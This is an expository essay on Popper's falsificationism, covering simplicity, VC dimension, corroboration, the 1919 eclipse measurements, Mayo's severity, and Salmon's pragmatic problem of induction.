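However, these figures do not match the definition. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, point out that three positions in a straight line already refute the ellipse theory, because a straight line meets an ellipse in at most two points. Strictly, then, the theory's dimension is two. If we allow for measurement error, three positions that appear to lie in a straight line might lie on a very long ellipse. Four positions can still refute the theory, for example if one lies well inside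 the triangle formed by the other three, so the dimension becomes three. The same reasoning gives three for circles and parabolas, so all three curves have the same dimension, although Popper introduced it to rank them.

Widening the families of curves partly repairs the mistake. Any three points lie on a circle or a straight line, and any five lie on some conic section, the family that includes ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas, so Popper's three and five are correct for these wider families. His verdict that circles are more falsifiable than ellipses also stands, because it follows from entailment, which he ranks above dimension when the two methods disagree. Entailment does not support his verdict on circles and parabolas.

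### Simplicity

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, but philosophers have found it hard to say what simplicity is or why it matters. Popper proposes that the simpler theory is the more falsifiable one. He writes that simple theories are worth having "because they tell us more" and because they are easier to test.

The mathematician Hermann Weyl discussed the case of twenty measurements that lie on a straight line. He objected to the argument that the true law must be a straight line because the result would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. The same argument would support any complicated curve through the twenty points, since it would be just as strange for them to lie on that curve by accident. Popper replies that the hypotheses differ in how easily the measurements could have refuted them. The third measurement could already have refuted the straight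 line, but no twenty measurements could have refuted a formula with twenty adjustable parameters, because such a formula can be made to fit any twenty points.

This leads Popper to treat the number of parameters as a measure of simplicity. He qualifies this because the number can fall for reasons unrelated to the law. If astronomers already know one point on a circular orbit, only two parameters remain open, as with a straight line. Knowing that point tells them something about this orbit but doesn't make the law that orbits are circles any simpler.

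In a later appendix, Popper argues that a theory with fewer parameters also has a lower logical probability. He divides the plane into small squares, so that only a finite number of different curves remain. If this leaves 100 distinguishable values for each parameter, there are 100³, or a million, possible circles and 100⁵, or ten billion, possible ellipses. If every curve is equally probable, the circle theory is 10,000 times less probable than the ellipse theory. He suggests 1/(d + 1) as a measure of content, which gives 1/4 for circles and 1/6 for ellipses. By contrast, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who had proposed counting parameters in 1921, gave simpler laws higher prior probabilities.

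Kargopoulos (1992), in *On the Simplicity of Curve Hypotheses*, credits Popper with a clear criterion and a reason for caring about simplicity, but notes that the theory applies clearly only to curves. Popper's reason is a good one for testing simple theories first, since scientists will find out sooner if those theories are wrong, but it doesn't yet justify expecting the straight line to predict the twenty-first measurement better than rival curves.

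### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension

Statistical learning theory, a branch of mathematics that began in Russia in the 1960s, does address that question. Its simplest problem is classification. Suppose a computer receives the height and weight of 1,000 people, each labelled male or female, and looks for a rule that will label other people correctly. If it may use any rule, it can always find one that fits the 1,000 people perfectly, so the fit is no reason to trust the rule. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way to measure how flexible a set of rules is.

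A set of rules shatters a group of n points if, for each of the 2ⁿ ways to label the points plus or minus, at least one rule in the set reproduces the labels. The set's VC dimension is the size of the largest group of points it can shatter. If it can shatter groups of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

A straight line across the plane can serve as a rule that labels every point on one side plus and every point on the other side minus. Three points at the corners of a triangle can be labelled in eight ways. In two of them, all the labels agree, and a line that misses the triangle produces the labelling. In the other six, one point differs from the other two, and a line can separate that point from them. Straight lines therefore shatter these three points, meaning that they can produce every possible labelling.

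Straight lines cannot shatter any four points, because there is always a way of labelling the points plus or minus that no line reproduces. If the points are the corners of a four-sided figure with no corner pointing inwards, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the diagonals cross. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from those three. If three of the points are in a row, no line can separate the middle one from its two neighbours. The VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is therefore three.

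The VC dimension resembles Popper's dimension in that if a set of rules shatters a group of points, no labels on those points can refute the claim that one of the rules is correct. But Corfield and colleagues show that the two dimensions differ. Popper's depends on the smallest group of points that can refute the claim. Three points in a row can do so for straight lines, which therefore have a Popper dimension of two. The VC dimension depends on the smallest size at which every group can refute the claim, which is four points for straight lines. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) proves that the smallest group a set of rules fails to shatter has at most one more point than the set's VC dimension, so a set with a low VC dimension is always easy to refute in Popper's sense.

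The reverse is not true, and the standard example also shows the problem with counting parameters. It uses rules that label a number x plus if sin(bx) is positive and minus otherwise. The only parameter, b, sets how fast the wave oscillates. Yet these rules shatter the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, however many are taken. The required b is π times a sum that starts at 1 and adds 10 if the first point should be minus, 100 if the second should be, 1,000 if the third should be, and so on. For the labels plus, minus, plus, this gives b = 101π. The values of bx are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and their sines are positive, negative and positive. Since this method works for every labelling of any number of these points, the VC dimension is infinite. Conversely, Corfield and colleagues cite support vector machines, classifiers that can have a great many parameters and a low VC dimension.

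Corfield and colleagues wrongly add that the sine rules shatter any finite set of points on the line. No value of b gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels plus, plus, minus and plus, respectively. So four well-chosen observations could refute the whole family, and its Popper dimension is at most three, even though its VC dimension is infinite.

A scientist who can choose which points to test will go straight to 1, 2, 3 and 4, while one who has to take the cases as they come may get only points that the sine rules can fit whatever their labels. Corfield and colleagues suggest that the real difference between the two theories is that Popper's scientists search for the cases most likely to prove them wrong, while the learner in the standard theory receives its cases passively. A 2013 chapter, *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*,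 accordingly finds that Popper's idea is closer to the theory of learning by membership queries, where the learner picks a case and asks for its label.

Universality also affects Popper's degrees of falsifiability and VC dimension differently. A law gains potential falsifiers when it is extended from planets to all heavenly bodies. When a set of rules is applied to a wider range of cases, its VC dimension can only stay the same or rise, because there are more groups of points that it might shatter.

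### What the VC dimension says about new cases

The VC dimension matters because it limits how far a rule's error rate on tested cases is likely to be from its true error rate, the rate it would show over all cases of that kind. Suppose first that someone chooses a single rule before testing it on 1,000 cases. By a standard result in probability, there is a 95 per cent chance that the two rates are within about 0.043 of each other.

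When a computer tries many rules and keeps the best, that rule may have done well by luck. But even infinitely many rules can differ on 1,000 cases only in the labels they give them. With two possible labels per case, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, a number with 302 digits. A set of rules with VC dimension three can produce at most about 167 million of them. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, explain that if a set of rules that can fit so few labellings fits the data, this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Popper's reply to Weyl rests on much the same idea.

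The standard form of the bound, for a set of rules with VC dimension d and a sample of n cases, is as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the set satisfies

true error ≤ observed error + √[(d × (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With d = 3, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 (95 per cent confidence), the first term under the root is 3 × (6.50 + 1), or about 22.5, and the second is ln 80, or about 4.4. Dividing their sum by 1,000 gives 0.0269, whose square root is about 0.16. A straight line that mislabels 5 per cent of the 1,000 people should therefore mislabel at most about 21 per cent of people in general. With 10,000 cases the gap shrinks to about 0.06. With 1,000 cases and a VC dimension of 100 it grows to about 0.64, which is useless because random guessing between two labels is wrong only half the time. The constants vary between versions of the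 theorem, and the version in von Luxburg and Schölkopf gives about 0.3 instead of 0.16.

If the VC dimension is infinite, no such guarantee holds for every possible source of data. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) even says that a finite VC dimension is, in a sense, necessary and sufficient for scientific induction to be possible. That is true only if the sample and the new cases come independently from the same probability distribution, which is the theorem's main assumption. The distribution can be anything, but it must not change. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think this assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits collected from many people. It is not reasonable for drug discovery, where chemists choose which compounds to test, so the tested compounds do not represent the rest.

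So the theorem does not solve Hume's problem, because it deduces a conclusion about new cases from the premise that they resemble the old ones, and that premise needs separate support. It does add a numerical measure to Popper's account. Corfield and colleagues complain that Popper never says in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* how far to trust the predictions of a well-tested theory. They think he might have welcomed a theory that describes a rule's probable accuracy without calling the rule probably true. Popper could have accepted the mathematics, but to use it for a forecast he would also have had to accept the premise that new cases resemble old ones.

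Large neural networks, which can have billions of parameters, often predict well where a bound of this kind gives no useful guarantee. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to 50,000 small photographs, and standard networks learned to reproduce the labels almost perfectly. The same kinds of network, when trained on the correct labels, classified most new photographs correctly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a measure of flexibility, Rademacher complexity, that depends on how well a set of rules can match the results of coin tosses. This measure is close to its maximum for these networks, so it cannot explain their success either. More recent explanations consider which of the many rules that fit the data is selected by training. Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or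 Different* (2025) that such networks can represent almost anything but favour simple rules. This allows the use of other bounds, which give each rule a weight before the data arrive and provide stronger guarantees for rules with greater weight. If this is right, a set of rules can yield good predictions without forbidding much, provided that training favours rules that suit the data. This is closer to Jeffreys's higher priors for simple laws than to Popper's preference for high content. Testing still matters as much as before, however. A trained network is a single fixed rule, so testing it on 1,000 new photographs from the same source will usually give its error rate to within about 0.04, however flexible the network was before training.

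## Corroboration and severe tests

Popper calls a theory corroborated when scientists have tried hard to refute it and failed. Its degree of corroboration measures how well it has withstood severe tests so far and does not predict its future performance.

### Crows and electrons

Popper compares the hypothesis that all crows are black with the hypothesis that the electron has the charge Robert Millikan measured. Millikan, an American physicist, found his value around 1910 by watching charged oil drops in an electric field. There have been far more sightings of black crows than measurements of the electron's charge. Popper still considers Millikan's hypothesis better corroborated, because its tests were more severe.

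A severe test is one that a theory would probably fail if it were false. Suppose that one crow in 10,000 is white. The law that all crows are black is then false, but it would still pass a test of 100 crows about 99 times out of 100. Careful measurement is a severe test of Millikan's value for the electron's charge, because if the true charge were 5 per cent larger, nearly every such measurement would show it.

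Popper has another reason for not counting instances. The law that all crows are black forbids only crows of other colours, so almost every place on earth is consistent with it, even an empty kitchen. He therefore counts a result in a theory's favour only if it follows from the theory together with other accepted statements. Repeating the same test adds less corroboration each time, but a test in a new field can add a great deal. Accounting for the tides corroborated Newton's theory more than correctly predicting one more position of Mars would have.

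A degree of corroboration is always relative to a date. Millikan's exact value for the electron's charge was well corroborated in 1920. But he had used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air, and in the 1930s physicists found that the charge was about 0.6 per cent larger than he had said, so by 1940 his value had been falsified. Both appraisals were correct when they were made, although the value had always been false.

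### The 1919 eclipse

Popper's model of a severe test was the measurement of starlight during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) explains that the risk involved in the prediction impressed him. He thinks a successful prediction should count only if people who did not know the theory would have expected a result incompatible with it.

The bending of light that Einstein predicted makes stars near the sun in the sky appear slightly farther from it. Astronomers can photograph those stars only during a total eclipse, and they compare the photographs with others of the same stars taken at night, months earlier or later, when the sun is elsewhere. The predicted shift is 1.75 seconds of arc at the edge of the sun, roughly the width of a small coin seen from two kilometres away, and half that for light passing twice as far from the sun's centre.

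Two other results seemed possible. Light might not bend at all, or it might fall towards the sun as ordinary matter does, which would give half of Einstein's figure, 0.87. According to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019), Eddington and Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, chose to call this half-deflection Newton's prediction. Einstein himself had predicted the smaller value before he completed his theory. Popper mentions in a footnote that classical physics can yield about half the effect. The astronomers therefore had to measure how much light bends, not just show that it does.

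Dyson sent two astronomers to Sobral in Brazil with two telescopes, while Eddington took one to Principe, an island off West Africa. *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) gives the following results from the photographic plates, with errors of one standard deviation. An astrograph is a telescope built for photographing the sky.

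| Telescope | Usable plates | Deflection at the sun's edge, in seconds of arc |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 |
| Principe astrograph | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 |
| Sobral astrograph | 16 | 0.93 or 1.52, with no error stated |

The 4-inch result lies 1.3 standard deviations above Einstein's prediction and 6.2 above the half-deflection. Clouds spoiled most of the Principe plates. The result from the two good plates is consistent with Einstein's prediction, but it is only 1.6 standard deviations from the half-deflection and could not have excluded that value on its own.

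The astronomers discounted the Sobral astrograph because its eclipse images were blurred. The telescope was back in focus that evening without adjustment, so they thought the sun had heated the mirror that fed light into it. They could not tell whether the heat had also changed the scale of the photographs. A change of scale also moves stars outwards or inwards, so it is easy to confuse with the deflection they were trying to measure. They got 0.93 arcseconds if they allowed for a change of scale, and 1.52 if they assumed that the heat had only blurred the images. Daniel Kennefick, a historian of physics, notes in *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) that the second figure is much closer to the results from the other two telescopes.

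In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour accused Eddington of bias. They argued that the astrograph plates from Sobral deserved about as much weight as those from Principe, and that an average of all three results would fall between the two predictions. Many later writers repeated the charge. But Dyson's team at Greenwich analysed the Sobral plates, and Dyson did not share Eddington's enthusiasm for Einstein. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody also find a mistake in the statistics. Earman and Glymour gave the astrograph result an error of 0.48, which reflects how much its individual measurements differ from one another but leaves out any error that affected all of them alike. Even if we accept 0.93 ± 0.48 and weight each result by the inverse square of its error, the average is about 1.82, slightly above Einstein's value.

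The critics would have a case if scatter were the only source of error. Eighteen measurements with a scatter of 0.48 would fix their mean to within about 0.11, and the average for all three telescopes would drop to about 1.24. But a mirror distorted by heat could shift the stars the same way on every plate, and taking more plates would not reduce that error. Anyone could see the blurring, whatever they thought of Einstein, so setting the plates aside seems justified. Dyson remained cautious until measurements from a 1922 eclipse in Australia showed a similar deflection.

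### Popper's formula

In 1934 Popper did not think that anyone could put a number on corroboration. He changed his mind in the 1950s and proposed a formula, which he reprinted in an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. It begins with the explanatory power of a hypothesis x with respect to evidence y:

E(x,y) = [P(y|x) − P(y)] / [P(y|x) + P(y)]

Here P(y) is the probability of the evidence without assuming the hypothesis. If a palmist's theory entails a prediction that had a probability of 0.9 anyway, E is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. If a theory entails a prediction that had a probability of only 0.05, E is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90. E is negative when the hypothesis makes the evidence less probable, and it reaches −1 when the evidence contradicts the hypothesis.

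The degree of corroboration is then

C(x,y) = E(x,y) × [1 + P(x)P(x|y)]

Popper gives universal laws a prior probability of zero, so the second factor makes no difference for them. He added it so that the maximum C of a hypothesis x equals its content, which he measures as 1 − P(x). A truth of logic has no content by this measure, so its maximum C is zero.

Popper uses coloured counters to show that C is not a probability. Suppose a counter is equally likely to be blue, green, red or yellow, and the evidence y is "it is not yellow", so that P(y) = 0.75. The evidence is certain if the counter is blue, and has a probability of 2/3 if the counter is not red, since it may then be blue, green or yellow.

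For "blue", E = (1 − 0.75)/(1 + 0.75) = 0.143, and C = 0.143 × (1 + 0.25 × 0.333) = 0.155. For "not red", E = (0.667 − 0.75)/(0.667 + 0.75) = −0.059, and C = −0.059 × (1 + 0.75 × 0.667) = −0.088.

The evidence lowers the probability of "not red" from 3/4 to 2/3 and raises that of "blue" from 1/4 to 1/3. If corroboration were the same as probability, the evidence would corroborate "not red" better than "blue", even though it counts against "not red".

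The same counters provide a more formal proof that C is not a probability. If the evidence is now "blue or yellow", the probabilities of "blue or green" and "blue or red" do not change, so C is zero for both. Together, those two hypotheses imply that the counter is blue, and C for "blue" is 0.375. But two statements are never more probable together than either is alone.

These examples show that the posterior probability P(x|y), which Carnap used as his "degree of confirmation", does not measure support. They are compatible with the Bayesian view that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability. C is positive in exactly those cases, so Popper and the Bayesian agree on whether evidence supports a hypothesis or counts against it.

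Norton objects that Popper's idea of risk relies on induction, because to call a prediction risky, someone has to judge what it was reasonable to expect without the theory. The formula represents this judgement as P(y). At the eclipse, the rival predictions of zero and 0.87 followed from other theories by deduction, so working them out required no induction. But a prediction that differs from a rival theory's is risky only if the rival deserved to be taken seriously, and Popper has no purely deductive way to decide whether it did.

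### Sincere attempts at refutation

Popper holds that C measures corroboration only if y reports the most severe tests that scientists have been able to design, in a sincere effort to overthrow the hypothesis. He says no formula can express this condition. Without such an effort, favourable evidence is easy to collect. For example, a physician who believes in a treatment could report only the patients who recovered, and the formula would give her theory a high score.

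He compares this with a condition that his opponents have to accept. People who assign probabilities to hypotheses must base them on all the evidence they have, and their formulas cannot show whether they left anything out. The comparison is fair, but the conditions differ in kind, because sincerity concerns the physician's state of mind rather than whether her records include all her patients. It is hard to see why her sincerity should matter if her test would have exposed a useless treatment anyway.

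### Theories that give only probabilities

No sequence of tosses strictly contradicts the law that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, and Popper saw that without some restriction, probabilistic laws could explain anything. For example, no observation contradicts the claim that particles move at random and that bodies obey the law of gravity only by coincidence. The coincidence is extremely improbable, but in a long enough history it will almost certainly happen at some time, and we may be living in that period.

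Popper therefore proposes a rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. For example, all the molecules in a small volume of gas might by chance crowd into one half of it for a moment. A physicist who saw this once but could not reproduce it would not have refuted the theory that the molecules move at random. If it happened every time she prepared the gas in a certain way, she would have to give up the theory. Under this rule, a reproducible result can falsify a theory that makes the result extremely improbable.

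Popper applies this to a coin. If the coin is fair, the number of heads in a million tosses has a 0.993 probability of being within 1,350 of 500,000. Before the test, Popper treats every number of heads from zero to a million as equally likely, so that range has a probability of about 0.0027. E is therefore above 0.99 if the count falls within it. In 100 tosses, the range with the same 0.993 probability runs from 37 to 63 heads, which is 27 of the 101 possible counts, so E is about 0.57. (Popper prints 0.76, apparently because he used half the correct value for P(y).) The longer test is more severe because 99.7 per cent of the possible counts fall outside the range a fair coin would almost always produce, compared with 73 per cent in the shorter test.

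The calculation works only because it uses a summary of the tosses. If the coin is fair, every complete sequence of 1,000 tosses has the same tiny probability, whether it is all heads or an irregular mixture, so that probability cannot count for or against the hypothesis. Someone therefore has to decide which feature of the sequence to test.

Scientists also have to decide how improbable a result must be to count as a refutation. Popper argued that the exact threshold hardly matters in physics, because samples of many billions of molecules produce almost the same limits whichever one is chosen. The choice matters a great deal in a medical trial with 100 patients. Popper later admitted that outside the extreme cases he had discussed, scientists need "very subtle statistical methods".

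### Mayo's account of severity

Mayo, who thought that Dorling had not solved Duhem's problem, has developed such methods into a general account of severe testing. On her definition, a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would probably have produced data that agreed with it less well if the claim were false. Severity depends on how often the method of testing would have exposed the error, not on the tester's sincerity.

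*First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2018) gives an example. A plant discharges water whose mean temperature should not exceed 150 degrees Fahrenheit. After an accident, engineers take 100 measurements at random times. Single measurements have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the mean of 100 has a standard error of 10/√100, or 1 degree. The engineers find a mean of 152 degrees.

To find how severely they have tested the claim that the true mean exceeds 151, suppose that the claim is false. The true mean is then 151 at most. The hardest case is exactly 151, since with a cooler true mean a lower result would be even more likely. If the true mean is 151, the observed 152 is one standard error above it, and a normally distributed result falls below that point 84 per cent of the time. The severity is therefore 0.84. The same calculation for other claims gives:

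| Claim about the true mean | Severity |
|---|---|
| Exceeds 150 | 0.98 |
| Exceeds 151 | 0.84 |
| Exceeds 152 | 0.50 |
| Exceeds 153 | 0.16 |

In Mayo's example, the engineers have good evidence that the water is too warm but almost none that it is above 153 degrees, which would be an emergency. A standard significance test would show only that the result was significant at about the 2.5 per cent level, which someone might wrongly take as evidence that the water is much too warm.

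The method also shows how little a theory may gain by surviving a test. If the engineers had found 151, the result would not have been significant, but it would have been weak evidence that the plant complies with the limit. If the true mean were just above 150, the test would have given a reading higher than 151 only about 16 per cent of the time. So the claim that the mean is no higher than 150 has a severity of only 0.16, while the claim that it is no higher than 152 has a severity of 0.84.

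Mayo uses a severity of 0.84 to describe how well the test could have detected an error. It is not the probability that the claim is true. A reader commenting on her article pointed out that in this example the number equals the posterior probability a Bayesian would calculate if every possible true mean had been equally likely beforehand. Mayo replied that agreeing on the number does not settle what it means. The number depends on the assumptions that the engineers chose the measurement times at random and that the readings follow a normal distribution. These auxiliary hypotheses need their own tests.

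Mayo is rather generous in calling 0.84 a good indication. By the same arithmetic, the result from the Sobral 4-inch telescope gives the claim that the deflection exceeds 0.87 a severity far above 0.999. But it also gives a severity of 0.90 to the claim that the deflection exceeds 1.75, which, if true, would mean Einstein was wrong. Later measurements agree with Einstein, so a claim can pass with a severity of 0.90 and still be false. This is unsurprising because a test with that severity passes a false claim up to a tenth of the time.

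Mayo's account also has the advantage of applying to one claim at a time. Norton complains that when a prediction succeeds, Popper can corroborate only the theory as a whole. Newton's mechanics, for example, passed tests for two centuries, but those successes did not support his belief in a state of absolute rest. This is the counterpart of Duhem's problem, which is how to decide which claim to blame when a prediction fails. On Mayo's account, the eclipse observations severely tested the claim that light bends by more than 0.87 seconds of arc. They did not severely test everything in general relativity, because a false theory of gravity that predicted the same bending would also have passed.

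### Predicting a fact and fitting it afterwards

General relativity had already accounted for Mercury's orbit when astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse. Einstein's calculated shift in the orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, agreed with the best measurements of the time, 45 ± 5. He knew the measured value before he started, but nobody knew the deflection of starlight until the eclipse. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the eclipse results better evidence for the theory than Mercury's orbit.

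*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) lists Leibniz, Whewell and Kuhn among the many supporters of the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to fit it. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science, argued that a theory could not predict a surprising result correctly by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes are suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar".

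The economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote a treatise on probability, called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, while a hypothesis made to fit the data may have no other support. In his view, that other reason gives the first hypothesis its extra support, so a mere guess gains nothing from being made before the data are seen.

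Popper replied that Keynes's view makes it hard to see why anyone constructs theories. If scientists want only the most secure knowledge, and successful predictions add nothing, they could stop at reporting what they have observed. Popper raises a good question about the aims of science, but it does not answer Keynes, who can want bold theories and still deny that it matters when the evidence was found.

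The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out a more direct argument by the philosopher Ronald Giere. If a scientist built a hypothesis to fit certain facts, those facts had no chance of refuting it, so they are no evidence for it. Colin Howson replied with an urn containing black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket many times, replacing it each time, and finds that 30 per cent of the draws are black. She concludes that about 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though she built it from them.

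Howson is right that the sample is evidence about the proportion of black tickets in the urn. But his example assumes that each draw is independent and that the urn stays the same. The percentage of black tickets drawn doesn't support those assumptions, because the sample would have had some percentage whether or not they were true. Similarly, in Popper's example of planetary orbits, the three positions that fix a circle are excellent evidence about its size if the orbit is a circle, but they are no evidence that it is one, because almost any three positions would have fitted. A fourth position can refute the circle just as well whether the astronomer recorded it before or after proposing the circle.

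On this view, how much a fact supports a theory depends on whether the theory could have been adjusted to fit it. Einstein's theory had no adjustable numbers that he could have set to produce 43 for Mercury. The philosopher Elie Zahar counted Mercury's orbit as a new fact for the theory because Einstein had not used it to construct the theory. Popper's condition is harder to satisfy. By 1915 every astronomer expected Mercury to go on moving as it had for decades, with or without Einstein's theory, so the prediction carried no risk in Popper's sense. His formula has the same difficulty, because E cannot be above zero if y is already known and P(y) is 1. To give Mercury any weight, Popper has to calculate P(y) from background knowledge that excludes the known orbit.

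Norton objects to making support depend on history at all. He thinks the case for evolution should rest on the fossils, the DNA comparisons and the other evidence, whether biologists found it by trying to refute Darwin or by accident. He adds that on Popper's account the same hypothesis can be acceptable from one scientist and ad hoc from another. Suppose someone says that the earth happens to be at rest in the ether at this moment. Whether this is ad hoc depends on whether the speaker had heard of the experiments that failed to find an ether wind. For Norton, the hypothesis is badly supported regardless of what the speaker knew.

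History does seem to matter in an example from Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same list of 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The first person only copied results he had already seen. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 600 billion billion billion, so the second person very probably has some way of knowing how the coin will land.

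Maher's case is consistent with Norton's main point, because the order of events in it is evidence about the person's method, which we cannot inspect. When we can inspect the grounds for a theory, as physicists could with Einstein's equations, we have much less need to know who predicted what and when. Advance prediction is still a useful safeguard, because it prevents scientists from unknowingly adjusting a theory to fit the results.

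This suggests that Popper asked for the wrong kind of history. The archaeologists who catalogued their whole site before forming a theory never tried to refute their claim that the inhabitants ate little fish. But if the inhabitants had eaten fish regularly, and if the soil preserves fish bones, a complete excavation would very probably have turned some up. It found none, so the claim passed a severe test, even though nobody thought of it until the digging was over.

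## Whether past tests give a reason to rely on a theory

Most people who use a theory need further predictions from it, as an engineer does when planning a bridge, although the archaeologists who catalogued their whole site may never need another. The pragmatic problem of induction, as Popper called it, is which theory it is rational to act on, and why. Wesley Salmon argued from 1965 onwards that Popper could not solve it.

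### The balloon on the aeroplane

Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, tells the story of a physicist who was waiting for take-off when he noticed a boy holding a helium balloon on a string. He asked the boy what the balloon would do when the aeroplane accelerated. The boy thought it would move towards the back of the cabin. The physicist said it would move forward, and a stewardess bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that he was wrong. The balloon moved forward. (Air is heavier than helium, so it presses towards the back of an accelerating cabin and pushes the balloon the other way.)

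The three people wanted a prediction for different reasons. The boy was curious, and the stewardess had a bottle of Scotch at stake. The physicist had found a good test of the theory that every loose object in an accelerating cabin moves backwards, since a helium balloon is also an exception to the rule that unsupported objects fall.

A false prediction can still make a good test of a theory. The theory about loose objects implied that the balloon would move back, and when it didn't, that showed the theory was wrong. But the stewardess acted on the same prediction and lost her bottle. Curious people also want the right answer, even when they have no practical use for it. Salmon mentions cosmologists who ask whether the universe will end by collapsing in a "big crunch". So we may go wrong if we choose which theories to believe or bet on by a rule that is good for choosing which ones to test.

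### Salmon's argument

Salmon argues, in outline, as follows:

1. Reports of observations describe the past and the present. Nothing about the future follows from them alone.
2. To predict anything, a person has to add a general premise, such as a law of nature.
3. Popper tells people not to use a premise that observation has refuted. But infinitely many generalisations remain unrefuted, and they disagree about the next case.
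4. A prediction is therefore rational only if there is a reason to choose one of these generalisations over the others.
5. Popper's reason is that one of them is better corroborated.
6. A theory's degree of corroboration describes how it did in past tests and implies nothing about how it will do in future ones.
7. So corroboration is no reason to choose one generalisation over another for making predictions.

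The sixth step looks the easiest to reject, and Salmon once rejected it himself. When he first criticised Popper, at a London conference in 1965, he assumed that calling a theory well corroborated says something about its future, which would mean that Popper was using induction under another name. John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, told Salmon that he had misread Popper, and Popper later agreed with Watkins. Popper described the degree of corroboration as "a critical report on the quality of past performance". On this account Popper does not use induction, but he has to accept Salmon's sixth step.

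Salmon wants a reason, however weak, for preferring one unrefuted theory to another when the outcome of the next case matters. He does not fault Popper for failing to guarantee the right prediction.

### Green and grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of two hypotheses with the same record and opposite predictions. Given a future date, say 1 January 2050, a thing is "grue" if either someone examines it before that date and it is green, or nobody examines it before then and it is blue.

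Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. By the definition, every one of them is also grue. So the same stones fit both of these hypotheses:

- All emeralds are green.
- All emeralds are grue.

Suppose that in 2051 a miner digs up an emerald that nobody has seen before. The first hypothesis implies that it is green, and the second implies that it is blue. The second hypothesis implies that the emeralds still in the ground in 2050 were blue all along, not that any emerald changes colour that year.

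Popper's measure of corroboration gives both hypotheses the same value. Let x be either hypothesis and y the report that the emeralds examined so far are green. Given that those stones are emeralds and were examined before 2050, each hypothesis entails y, so P(y|x) is 1 for both. P(y) does not depend on the hypothesis, so the explanatory power E is also the same. Since Popper gives every universal law a prior probability of zero, the degree of corroboration C is the same too. The tests were equally severe, because a blue emerald would have refuted both hypotheses.

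One objection is that "grue" mentions a date, and Popper does not allow a law of nature to treat one date differently from another. Goodman replied by introducing "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before 2050 and to green things not examined before then. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word that mentions a date. Philosophers still argue about whether the two languages are on a par, since anyone can see that a stone is green without knowing the date. But even if Popper may refuse to call the grue hypothesis a law, his refusal is a decision about which statements scientists should propose, and it gives a jeweller no reason to expect green stones in 2051.

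A follower of Popper could also say that nobody has any use for the grue hypothesis. *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020) describes Popper's rule that when observation contradicts a theory, scientists may accept a revision only if it solves another problem besides the contradiction. Replacing "green" with "grue" solves no problem. That gives a mineralogist a good reason not to spend time on the grue hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is false.

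### Watkins: nothing else to go on

In his 1968 reply to Salmon, Watkins describes someone who must choose between two contradictory hypotheses. The possible gains and losses do not favour either one, and doing nothing would itself be a choice. Watkins says it is rational to choose the better corroborated hypothesis, since the person "has nothing else to go on".

Salmon points out that the person could choose between hypotheses in many ways other than by corroboration. They could toss a coin, pick the hypothesis with fewer letters, or take whichever comes first alphabetically. These methods are silly, and Watkins presumably meant that there is no other rational one. But this assumes that going by corroboration is rational, which is what Salmon asked him to show. Every method, including this one, could be irrational, as a sceptic who follows Hume would expect.

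Watkins may have thought so little argument was needed because he distinguished preferring a statement from thinking it more certain. He accepted that all statements about the external world are equally uncertain, but he thought people could still have a good reason to prefer one to another. A scientist may prefer a theory because it explains more than its rivals, without thinking it any more certain. This makes sense for a scientist deciding what to work on, but the stewardess cares only about which way the balloon will go. If "it will move back" and "it will move forward" are equally uncertain, she has no reason to bet on either at even odds.

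### Popper: prefer the best-tested theory but do not rely on it

Popper endorsed Watkins's reply in 1974 and added his own, which split the pragmatic problem into the questions of which theory people should rely on and which they should prefer as a basis for action. He answers that they should rely on none, because nobody has shown any theory to be true or reliable, but that they should prefer the best tested. He calls this preference rational "in the most obvious sense of the word", because the best-tested theory is the one that has done best in critical discussion so far, and he knows of nothing more rational than that.

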